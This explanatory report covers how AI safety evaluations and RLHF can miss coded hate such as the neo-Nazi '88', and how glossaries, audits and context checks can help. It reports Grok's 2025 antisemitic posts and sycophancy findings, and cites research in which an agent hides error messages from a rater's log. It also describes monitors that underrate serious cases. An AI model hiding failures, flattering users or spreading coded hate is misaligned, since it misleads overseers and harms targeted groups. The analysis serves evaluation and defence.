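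OpenAI also tried to estimate how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that nobody had thought to describe. Staff removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still caught examples of that category. It gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half of them serious. This mattered because human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated serious.

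The same method would work well for codes. If a judge's prompt contains a glossary, the project can delete an entry and see whether the judge still flags outputs that use that code. This gives some idea of how well the judge will do on codes missing from the glossary. The estimate is likely to be optimistic, because the judge may have learned the deleted code from its training data, whereas a new code would be in neither the glossary nor the training data.

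### Auditing outputs that the graders passed

Planted items can only contain codes that somebody on the project knows. To find other codes, the project can give experts a random sample of the outputs that its graders passed.

In the example, the graders passed 9,655 outputs, of which 250 were harmful. If experts check 300 of the passed outputs at random, they should find about eight harmful ones. Scaling eight in 300 up to all 9,655 gives an estimate of about 257 missed harmful outputs. Adding the 250 harmful outputs that the graders correctly flagged gives an estimated harm rate of 5.1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.8% to 7.5%. The project can use this method without knowing the graders' sensitivity or which codes they missed.

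An audit may find no harmful outputs even when some were passed. If a share p of the passed outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if experts find no cases in 300, the true share could still be up to about 1%, with 95% confidence, which is about 97 of the 9,655 passed outputs. In general, this upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

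The rule assumes that the experts miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of coded harm, the limit after a clean audit of 300 outputs rises to 1.25%. Experts can also disagree, as the Chicago study showed, so at least two of them should check each output where possible.

Random audits require large samples when harm is rare. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 0.1%, experts would have to check 3,000 outputs and find no misses. The project can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where codes seem likely, then weighting the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,655 passed outputs match a word list, and these contain 200 of the 250 misses. If the experts check 150 matching outputs and 150 others, instead of 300 chosen at random, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 88 to 63. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the outputs that don't match the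 list. The experts still need to check some of these to find codes missing from the list.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced coded and explicit antisemitism on the same day. CBS News reported that Grok identified a person in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact explains that the phrase refers to an antisemitic meme that people sometimes use in response to Jewish surnames. The DOGBENCH list contains a close variant, "every single time".

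A grader who didn't know the meme might flag this post for attacking a named person, or pass it as criticism of a cruel remark. The grader would not record antisemitism in either case. An evaluation that counts hate separately from harassment could therefore miss the coded harm even when the grader flags the output.

When users asked about the surname, Grok called the phrase a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about surnames that are often Jewish. Evaluators could also ask a model what it meant by an odd phrase. The answer can be a useful lead, but a model can make up an explanation afterwards, so someone should check it against a reference work.

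Grok's output then became explicitly harmful. When asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted several posts, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a later apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed a code update that was separate from the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours.

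If that explanation is right, even a perfect evaluation of the language model alone would have missed the problem. Audits therefore need to include outputs from the live product. They also need to be frequent, because 16 hours is about 2% of a month. If Grok's output were spread evenly over the month, a random monthly audit of 300 outputs would include only about seven from those 16 hours.

### What the ADL measured

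The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) studies codes, so it is well placed to test models for them. In January 2026, it published an index of how six leading models respond to antisemitic and extremist content. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) explains that researchers held more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, and that both people and AI models assessed the chats. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100.

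The models were better at rejecting old prejudices, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than at dealing with extremist material. They did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries repeated arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that the theory was harmful. This suggests that a project should plant its test items in several kinds of task, because a model that rejects a harmful idea when asked about it directly may still repeat it in a summary.

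However, the index doesn't measure how often the models produce harm. Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* reports that the testers didn't give a bare refusal full credit, because they wanted models to correct false premises and point users to reliable sources. A refusal to write the hiking note would do no harm but would still lose points, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that a fifth of the responses were harmful.

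ADL also divided its results by topic and type of task, but its announcement gives no separate score for coded expressions. Such a score would have been valuable. In a talk described in the same Jewish Journal article, Matthias Becker, who directs the Decoding Antisemitism project, argued that antisemitism often appears through insinuation and coded language.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some of the violation rates are so low that small grading errors could change them greatly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates from automatic labels that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000 outputs.

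If the automatic grader had no false alarms but caught only half of all violations, the true rate would be twice the reported rate. If it wrongly flagged 40 harmless outputs in 100,000, most of the reported violations would not be real. To show that fewer than 0.05% of passed outputs were violations, experts would need to audit about 6,000 of them and find none. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for large increases from one model to the next. These comparisons require less precision, but they could still miss a shift from explicit to coded harm.

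Companies also have more reason to investigate bad scores than good ones. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about hate, where a score of 1 means that the grader found no violations, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.943 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.868. OpenAI investigated the lower score and found that it came from requests to translate disallowed content, which its policies allow models to translate. A perfect score gives no similar reason to look for missed harm. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, three models scored 1.000 for hate and three others scored 0.965 or 0.982. These scores would fit a test with only 57 prompts. If the test was that small, then by the rule of three, a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5% on similar prompts, even if the grader missed nothing.

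Coded hate can also go unnoticed in an overall score. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic combines single-turn tests from 16 policy areas and seven languages into one rate of harmless responses. The rate was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website. The tests count a response as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm the user requested. A grader who interprets this definition narrowly could count the hiking note as harmless.

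Anthropic uses more specialised tests for longer conversations. Its policy experts write a description of a user's aims and tactics, and a model plays that user. The newest tests cover influence operations, including manipulation that looks like an ordinary task such as editing copy. An expert on extremist groups could write similar descriptions for coded hate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing for hidden intent with conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message in them reveals the danger, but the whole conversation can. The card describes no equivalent test for coded hate. The hiking note would suit one well, because neither the request nor the 88 is enough on its own to reveal the intent.

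## What a model learns from ratings that miss coded harm

Companies also train their models on grades, so a missed code can affect what a model later writes. If raters see nothing wrong with the 88 at the end of the hiking note, training may leave the model just as likely to add the number, or even make it more likely to. The outcome depends on how many raters know the code and how the others rate the rest of the note.

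### From preferences to rewards

The reward model in RLHF has to turn raters' choices between pairs of outputs into a score for each output. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2.9, the chance is 95%. The formula also works backwards, from choices to rewards:

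r(A) − r(B) = log(share preferring A / share preferring B)

The reward model gets no information about who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an output to the alternatives. Training therefore produces the same reward model whether 5% of raters rejected an output because they recognised a neo-Nazi code or because they clicked the wrong button.

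### A worked example

The next stage trains the language model to produce outputs with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the rewards change the model more. For any two outputs, the odds of one against the other change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β).

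Suppose raters compare two versions of the hiking note, one ending in 88 and a clean one ending in "See you there." Informed raters prefer the clean note 95% of the time. Uninformed raters prefer it only 45% of the time, because they find the other one livelier. If 10% of raters are informed, the overall share preferring the clean note is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 45% = 50%

The two notes then get the same reward, and the reward model learns no penalty for the code. With fewer informed raters, the coded note gets the higher reward. The table uses β = 0.1:

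| Informed raters | Prefer the clean note | Change in reward for the coded note | Odds of the coded note after training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 45% | +0.20 | 7.4 times higher |
| 5% | 47.5% | +0.10 | 2.7 times higher |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | unchanged |
| 20% | 55% | −0.20 | 7.4 times lower |
| 30% | 60% | −0.41 | 58 times lower |

If the starting model ended 1% of these notes with 88 and 5% of raters knew the code, the trained model would do so about 2.7% of the time.

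If the note contained a slur that every rater recognised instead of the 88, and each rater preferred the clean note 95% of the time, the note with the slur would score 2.9 lower in reward and its odds would fall by a factor of about six trillion. Real training is much less exact, but the same process makes the code more common while almost eliminating the slur.

The informed raters can't change this much by objecting more strongly. If they made up 10% of the pool and chose the clean note every time, the overall share preferring it would rise only from 50% to 50.5%.

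Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. If 5% of raters know the code, a majority vote of five random raters would choose the clean note 45.3% of the time instead of 47.5%. The coded note would gain 0.19 in reward, and its odds would be multiplied by 6.5 instead of 2.7.

There is some evidence that majority votes also lose useful information in real training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the ratings. The models' toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with training on every rating, 0.229 with averaged ratings, and 0.158 with majority labels. Averaging also leaves one label per response, so having fewer labels can't be the main reason majority voting did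 worse. However, GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, so any code it missed would not have counted.

### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the starting model produces coded outputs at all. Training multiplies an output's starting probability, so a probability of zero stays zero. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If a model shows some behaviour with probability p before training, the change in that probability includes the factor p(1 − p). A model that wrote 88 in one note in a million would still almost never write it after a 2.7-fold increase.

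Models seem likely to produce widely used codes at least occasionally, because they train on internet text that contains them. A user can also invite a code, for example by asking for a sign-off that a particular group will recognise.

The raters must also see coded outputs next to clean ones. If 1% of outputs are coded and raters compare 10,000 random pairs, only about 200 pairs will contain one of each. With so few pairs, the estimated difference in reward has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the expected gain of 0.10. The coded note would have the higher estimated reward in roughly three out of four such datasets, so chance may determine whether training rewards or penalises a rare code.

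The result also depends heavily on the 45% figure. If uninformed raters were indifferent between the two notes, making 5% of the raters informed would be enough to cut the coded note's odds by a factor of 2.5. The code becomes more likely only when something else about the output appeals to raters who don't recognise the code.

One such appeal could be that a response does what the user wants. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed got the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. A note that ends in 88 also gives the user what they asked for, so raters who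 don't know the code might prefer it to a plainer note.

The same study includes the best direct test of the mechanism. The researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The difference in reward therefore predicted the direction of the change, though this result concerns agreement with users rather than codes.

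The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and its result is sensitive to β. At β = 1, a gain of 0.10 would raise the coded note's odds by only about 11%.

### Raters who see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of RLHF for raters who lack some of the relevant information. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. If a package is missing from the log, the agent may have skipped it or hidden the error from a failed installation. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, so RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors.

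In general, training on such feedback favours behaviour that looks good to the rater over behaviour that is good. Lang and colleagues prove that when the two conflict, the trained model must do at least one of two things, compared with the best possible model:

- Deceptive inflation: the model makes raters overestimate it more, and so appears to do better.
- Overjustification: the model makes raters underestimate it less, but does worse overall.

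These definitions depend only on the rater's errors and the model's results, so they don't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

The theory fits coded harm quite well. An uninformed rater sees every character of the hiking note but misses its second meaning, and so rates the note too highly. If training makes such notes more common, that is deceptive inflation. Overjustification could come from raters who are suspicious of every 88. They might teach a model to explain to radio operators, who already know the code, that 88 means "hugs and kisses".

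Lang and colleagues also asked whether a training system could correct for what the rater misses if it knew exactly what that was. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while the corrected version found it three times. But if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the rater's choices contain no information about which is better. An uninformed rater treats a neo-Nazi's 88 and a radio operator's 88 as the same harmless number, so someone has to supply the information about how bad the rater would consider the neo-Nazi's 88 if they understood it, because no formula can recover it from those choices.

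The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values, but a real project pools ratings from people who know different things. For pooled ratings, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. The range can show where raters probably disagreed for hidden reasons. In their tests, the model detected that some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It might also detect codes that a fair number of raters know, but if only one in twenty knows a code, the disagreement could be hard to distinguish from noise.

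### What happened to hidden prejudice

No published study appears to have measured how often a model uses coded expressions before and after RLHF. DOGBENCH tested only finished models, so its results can't show what each stage of training contributed. The nearest evidence comes from research on prejudice that models don't state openly.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) measured which adjectives language models associated with the writers of texts in African American English or Standard American English. The paper called a prejudice covert if dialect alone triggered it, and overt if it appeared when the prompt mentioned African Americans. It compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was.

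| Favourability of stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Higher numbers are more favourable. The overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the small change in the covert ones could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In terms of the worked example, raters never made the comparison that could have produced a penalty.

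The theory predicts this, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI may have changed other things between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the averages come from only nine prompts. Dialect also isn't a code. The harm lay in how the models judged a writer, not in a hidden message in their own text.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. One version had also been through alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. When the researchers asked directly whether "black" was related to things such as revolvers, alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", a test on which a model with no preference would score 50%, alignment increased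 biased answers from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, the researchers examined the internal representations of a smaller Llama 3 model. After alignment, the model was more likely to represent "black" and "white" in the matching task as colours and less likely to represent them as races. When the researchers replaced those representations with those from a prompt about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The researchers suggest that a model's safeguards don't activate unless it represents the prompt as involving race.

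Some of the apparent bias may not be racial, however. Revolvers are often black, and the large model gave the "biased" answer 93.6% of the time when the prompts stated that the words were colours. Either way, alignment made the model less likely to consider the second meaning of an ambiguous word. If the same happened with 88, a model could have learned the code and still write it without triggering its safeguards.

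### Training against visible toxicity

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied harmful responses that contain no openly offensive words. These include coded harm but also other forms, such as sarcasm. They found that reinforcement learning could make a model's toxicity harder to detect if the reward favoured implicit toxicity.

No company would choose that reward on purpose. A more realistic version of the experiment penalised only the toxicity that an existing classifier could detect. Human annotators marked 54% of the model's responses as toxic before this training and 21% afterwards. On average, five classifiers missed 77% of the toxic responses before the training and 86% afterwards.

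These percentages give approximate numbers for every 100 responses:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic responses that the classifiers caught | 13 | 3 |
| Toxic responses that the classifiers missed | 41 | 18 |

The training more than halved even the toxicity that the classifiers missed. That is better than the worked example would suggest, since harm that the classifiers miss should not be penalized. But toxicity fell by 61%, whereas measured by the classifiers the fall would be about 77%, and the classifiers missed most of the toxicity that remained.

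The model may have become milder in general, which would reduce sarcastic insults along with open ones. This might not reduce codes in friendly notes in the same way, because those notes are already mild. The researchers had first trained their model to produce implicit toxicity, so an ordinary model would start from a much lower rate of it.

### When a model does the rating

In many projects, a model judge now makes some or all of the comparisons, a method known as AI feedback. A large pool of human raters will usually include a few who know the code, and their choices reduce the reward for using it. If a single model judge labels everything and doesn't know the code, it will miss the code throughout the dataset.

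If an AI judge never recognises 88 as a code but otherwise shares the uninformed raters' preferences, the coded note gains 0.20 in reward, and its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1. A judge that always recognises the code and chooses as the informed raters do would lower the note's reward by 2.9. Human raters could match that only if nearly all of them were informed, so a good judge could do far better than an ordinary pool of people. AI feedback therefore makes it more important to test the judge first, under the same instructions it will have when it labels the training data.

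Wen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge to label responses as training data for a reward model, partly because it was cheaper than hiring people. When they checked its labels by hand, they found that nearly 30% of the responses it had labelled non-toxic were implicitly toxic. Current judges are much stronger, but any judge's errors become part of the reward.

As with human raters, agreement checks won't reveal a gap that repeats in all the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about biases that raters share because of their working conditions.

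Switching to another reward model may not help either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different social groups. Some models matched those opinions much better than others, but they ranked the groups in much the same order. If reward models also miss the same codes, switching between them will change little.

A project might instead tell its judge to rate as a member of the group that a code targets, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this would work. It found that such instructions shifted all of a judge's ratings up or down, in a direction that had no reliable connection with the group's views. For politeness, only 5 of the 11 group profiles shifted the judge's ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

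### Penalising harmless language

A reward model can also wrongly give harmless dialect a slightly lower score, and training will amplify that penalty just as it amplifies a small gain for a code. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.10 divides the odds of dialect by 2.7.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this problem. They took prompts and responses with known preferences, mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, and used a rule-based program to translate them into African American Language. On average, the reward models picked the preferred response 4 percentage points less often after translation. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

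Some of the errors affected safety. Given a mainstream English request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. After translation into African American Language, it preferred a response that gave out a PIN. Another model preferred a supportive answer to a question about where to have a sick dog put down, but a refusal when the text was in African American Language. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English replies than to replies in African American Language. Training on such rewards would steer conversations away from the user's dialect.

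The translations may explain part of this. Speakers of the dialect had earlier rated text from one of the translation methods as only moderately natural, and a reward model might reasonably give awkward text a lower score. On pairs of texts written by people, 6 reward models scored mainstream English higher, 9 scored African American Language higher, and 2 showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test shows how large the bias is in practice.

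Newer work suggests that models still react to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that the predicted sentiment changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. found that extra training reduced the bias for some stereotypes when a model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when it saw both dialects together. This could matter for AI feedback, where judges often compare two outputs side by side.

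Making raters or judges more suspicious so that they miss fewer codes could easily make this problem worse, because an unfamiliar spelling in African American Language can look as strange to an outsider as an unfamiliar code.

### Can a model avoid codes that its raters missed?

The worked example may well be too pessimistic, because it treats the reward for each output as separate, as if penalising slurs had no effect on the rewards for codes. Real reward models are usually language models themselves, so they have probably learned about 88 in pretraining. If a reward model represents 88 and an open Nazi slogan in similar ways, penalties for the slogan could carry over to 88 even if no rater recognises the code.

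With 5% of raters informed, the coded note gains 0.10 while an explicit slur loses 2.9. If just 3.5% of the slur's penalty also applied to the code, the gain would disappear. This is consistent with the result from Wen and colleagues, in which penalizing visible toxicity also reduced the invisible kind.

In the comparison by Hofmann and colleagues, the improvement in overt stereotypes did not extend to covert ones. They also found that larger models processed African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the aligned model could still recognise race when the context was clear, but it didn't apply that knowledge to the ambiguous colour words. When typically Black and white names replaced those words, its biased answers fell to 38.5%.

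Pretraining knowledge may therefore protect a model better when something in the context suggests a code's second meaning. A model might be more likely to recognize the second meaning of 88 in the request from a "European heritage" group than in an innocent-looking request.

A company can give its model judge a written principle, such as "prefer the response that carries no hateful message, including a hidden one", and train on the judge's choices. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or models, because it avoids inheriting the biases of human raters. A clear principle could close a rule gap and prompt the judge to use what it has learned about codes, but it can't close a knowledge gap, because the judge has to detect a hidden message before it can apply a rule about one.

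A direct experiment could settle much of this. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which a neutral model writes responses, a biased judge chooses between them, and the neutral model then trains on those choices. To study codes, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same prompts and change only the feedback:

1. A judge with ordinary instructions labels the pairs.
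2. The same judge also receives a written principle against hidden hate, with no list of codes.
3. The judge receives the decoded meanings as well.
4. The judge has ordinary instructions, but experts first remove every pair that contains a coded output.

If the fourth copy uses codes less often than the starting model did, penalties for explicit harm must have carried over to codes. If code use falls more in the second copy than in the first, that would show that the principle helps, and a further fall in the third would show how much the judge was still missing.

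Experts who know the codes should grade outputs from before and after training, without knowing which are which. The researchers should leave some codes out of both the training pairs and the decoded meanings, to test whether what the model learns extends to codes the judge never labelled. They would need about 1,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.7%. They should also ask for messages between radio operators, because a model that has learned never to write 88 would do well on the hiking notes but fail on the radio messages.

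## Giving graders a glossary and context without flagging innocent uses

A sentence is enough to tell a grader that 88 can be a neo-Nazi code, but covering hundreds of codes requires a glossary and a way to show graders the relevant entry when they need it. A grader who has just read the entry for 88 may then flag innocent uses, even though most people who write the number are not neo-Nazis.

### What an entry needs

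Several experiments described so far took their codes from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, which lists 340 dog whistles and more than 1,000 variants of them. Each entry gives the dog whistle's hidden meaning, the kind of group that uses it, and its register (formal politics or informal online talk). The entry also links to a source for the explanation and quotes at least one real use, with who said it, where and when.

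The paper includes the entry for "sex-based rights" as a sample. The entry lists the hidden meaning as a claim that transgender people threaten women's rights, and its example is a tweet the novelist J.K. Rowling posted on June 28, 2020. A dated example lets a grader compare an output with a real use and see how old the evidence is.

The sample entry has no field for innocent uses, though graders need those just as much. The ADL lists innocent uses in its entry on 88, and its hate symbols database is also the better source for number codes. Firstpost reported that the ADL launched the database in 2000, partly to help police and school officials recognise extremist activity. The ADL's site now shows 231 entries.

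Many of the numbers are common. The ADL lists 12, 13, 28, 38 and 43 as symbols of particular gangs or groups, and 18 as a code for Adolf Hitler. A program that searched for all of these would flag a large share of texts that contain a date, a price or an age.

An entry for 88 that draws on both models might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hidden meaning | "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter) |
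| Who uses it | White supremacists, including neo-Nazis |
| Where it appears | Sign-offs, screen names, tattoos, names of groups; often next to 14 |
| Innocent uses | Birth year, racing number, "hugs and kisses" between radio operators, good luck in Chinese culture, ordinary quantities |
| Examples | The hiking note (coded); a message between radio operators (innocent) |
| Source | ADL, with the date of the last check |

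Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that their glossary has limits. They are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they list, and members of those groups have little reason to check the entries. All the entries are in English, and most come from American politics and culture. Codes also keep appearing and falling out of use.

The glossary also includes everyday financial terms, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve." Antisemites use these as codes, but most people who mention them are talking about finance. Other terms come from the group they now target, such as "goy," a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have adopted as a signal to each other. An entry therefore shows that someone has documented a hidden use, but not how often people use the term that way.

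### From a match to a judgement

A project could use the glossary in four steps:

1. A program searches each output for listed terms and their variants.
2. It retrieves the entries for the terms it finds, and no others.
3. The grader sees the output, those entries and the surrounding conversation, including the user's request.
4. The grader writes down what the term means in this output and why, then gives a grade.

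The best test of the first three steps is in *From Utterances to Networks* by Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026). They wanted to track slang on Reddit, where the moderators of some communities keep glossaries. They had people label 1,333 comments from 23 communities, then gave small language models each comment, the comments it replied to, and either one glossary entry or the community's whole glossary. The models had to decide which terms carried their glossary meaning.

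The best model, Gemma-4-E4B, had an F1 score of 93.44% when given one glossary entry and 83.98% when given the whole glossary. Llama 3.1 8B fell further, from 86.55% to 63.19%. The researchers attribute the drop to longer prompts, which often led models to add commentary instead of following the output format. For their main analysis, they therefore searched for terms first and supplied only the matching entries, and the best model processed 10,000 comments in about four minutes.

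The terms tested were fan and hobby slang, and people have no reason to deny what those mean, so scores on dog whistles would probably be lower. The drop is still a good reason not to paste a 340-entry glossary into every prompt.

Evidence on definitions is less encouraging. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026) found that GPT-4o detected 93.58% of the incidents in one dataset without definitions and 93.76% with them, but that definitions substantially reduced the share it detected in another dataset. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) gave eight open models either a short definition or a full policy with examples. The full policy didn't reliably help, and some models did worse with it, though prompts that guided the model's reasoning could make the policy more useful.

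Both studies supplied general definitions of antisemitism, which probably gave the judge little new information. The meaning of a specific code is more likely to be new, so these results are only weak evidence against using a glossary.

General guides to how codes work can also make graders less accurate if they are too narrow. Firoozfar and colleagues found that all three of their judges did worse with either of two older classifications of coded language than with no guide. GPT-5.4 judged 78.5% of posts correctly without a guide, but only 76.6% and 76.9% with these two. One of them covered ways of disguising names in Chinese, which may be why it didn't help with English TikTok captions.

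The surrounding conversation seems to matter at least as much as the definition. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) found that giving models the sentence around a queer slang term eliminated completely wrong definitions in a sample that people checked, although some answers still missed cultural nuances. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) found that most of the older models it tested did better when they also saw who had written a post. For a chatbot's output, the nearest equivalent of this context is the user's request, such as the one mentioning "European heritage" in the hiking example.

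*Case as Judge* (2026) describes an alternative that uses past decisions instead of policy text. The system stores labeled cases, and each one that is similar enough to a new post counts as one vote. People can correct the system by editing the stored cases. To handle 88, it would need stored examples of both coded and innocent notes, and a similarity measure that can tell them apart even when nearly all their words are the same.

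### Finding codes that nobody has listed

A glossary doesn't help graders recognize codes that are missing from it. Sasse and colleagues built a benchmark called FETCH to test whether software can find such codes. The software receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in them, and has to find the rest.

Their own method, EarShot, converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the posts closest in meaning to those that contain a known code. In one version, a language model reads these neighbours and lists any dog whistles. Another version, which needs less computation, discards the neighbours that a model classifies as harmless and extracts keywords from the rest.

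The table shows the best result for each collection, plus one more for Twitter. Precision is the share of suggestions that were right, and recall is the share of missing codes that the program found. The F0.5 score combines the two but gives precision more weight, because people have to check every suggestion. A perfect score is 100.

| Collection | EarShot version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
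| Reddit, 16,000 posts | Model lists codes | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.29 |
| Gab, 300,000 posts | Keywords | 14.8% | 1.7% | 5.70 |
| Twitter, 7 million posts | Keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.63 |
| Twitter, 7 million posts | Model lists codes | 0.9% | 60.3% | 1.17 |

The older methods the researchers tested all scored below 6. EarShot scored 23.29, but on an artificially easy collection in which GPT-4 had already identified a dog whistle in every post. On Twitter, the keyword version found only about two of the roughly 140 missing codes. The other version found most of them, but a reviewer would have to reject about 100 suggestions for each correct one.

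The method misses codes partly because its hate speech classifier discards posts that look harmless, which is where codes are hardest to see. On Gab, the method mostly found open slurs. The systems also missed emoji, phrases with common innocent uses, and recent codes such as "jogger", which racists began using in 2020.

These scores probably understate what is possible now. The language models tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters and are several generations old. The scoring also counts a real dog whistle as a mistake if the glossary doesn't list it, even though the test is meant to measure how well models find new ones.

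Once a program has suggested a term, someone still has to work out what it means. *IYKYK* reports that Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of terms from a misogynist forum when it received little more than the word, and 90.3% when it also received fuller instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts that used the word. In a related task, models had to decide whether a word was in-group language. Example posts helped them find more of the real terms but also led them to mistake ordinary words for in-group language more often.

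### When only one match in fifty is coded

Suppose a project searches its outputs for "88" and finds 1,000 matches, 20 of which use the code. If it flags every match, 2% of its flags are right. If it adds a context check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it catches 16 of the 20 coded outputs and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 innocent ones.

| Method | Coded outputs flagged | Innocent outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
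|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match only | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Match and context check | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The check removes 95% of the false alarms and misses 4 of the 20 coded outputs, but three out of four flags are still wrong. Catching all 20 would raise the share of correct flags to only 29%, while increasing the specificity to 99% would raise it to 62%, because innocent uses are far more common. For a term like 88, a project should therefore put most of its effort into recognising innocent uses.

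The same check would look far better on a typical benchmark. If half of the 1,000 outputs were coded, it would flag 400 coded outputs and 25 innocent ones, so 94% of its flags would be right. A project can't rely on that figure unless its own outputs contain a similar share of coded ones.

A check whose flags are right a quarter of the time can still be useful if people review them, because they have to read 65 outputs instead of 1,000. It is much less suitable for penalising a model or blocking a response automatically.

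### Who pays for false alarms

Someone born in 1988 may ask a chatbot for a username that ends in 88. A Chinese shopkeeper may want 88 in a price or a phone number because the word for eight sounds like the word for getting rich. Chinese speakers also sign off online messages with 88 because it sounds like "bye-bye", so even an 88 at the end of a message, where it looks most suspicious in the hiking note, can be innocent. If graders flag such outputs and a company trains on the flags, its chatbot may learn to refuse to help these people or lecture them about Nazis.

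Reclaimed slurs pose the opposite problem to codes, because they look hateful but are friendly or proud when used within the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four specialised moderation tools on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

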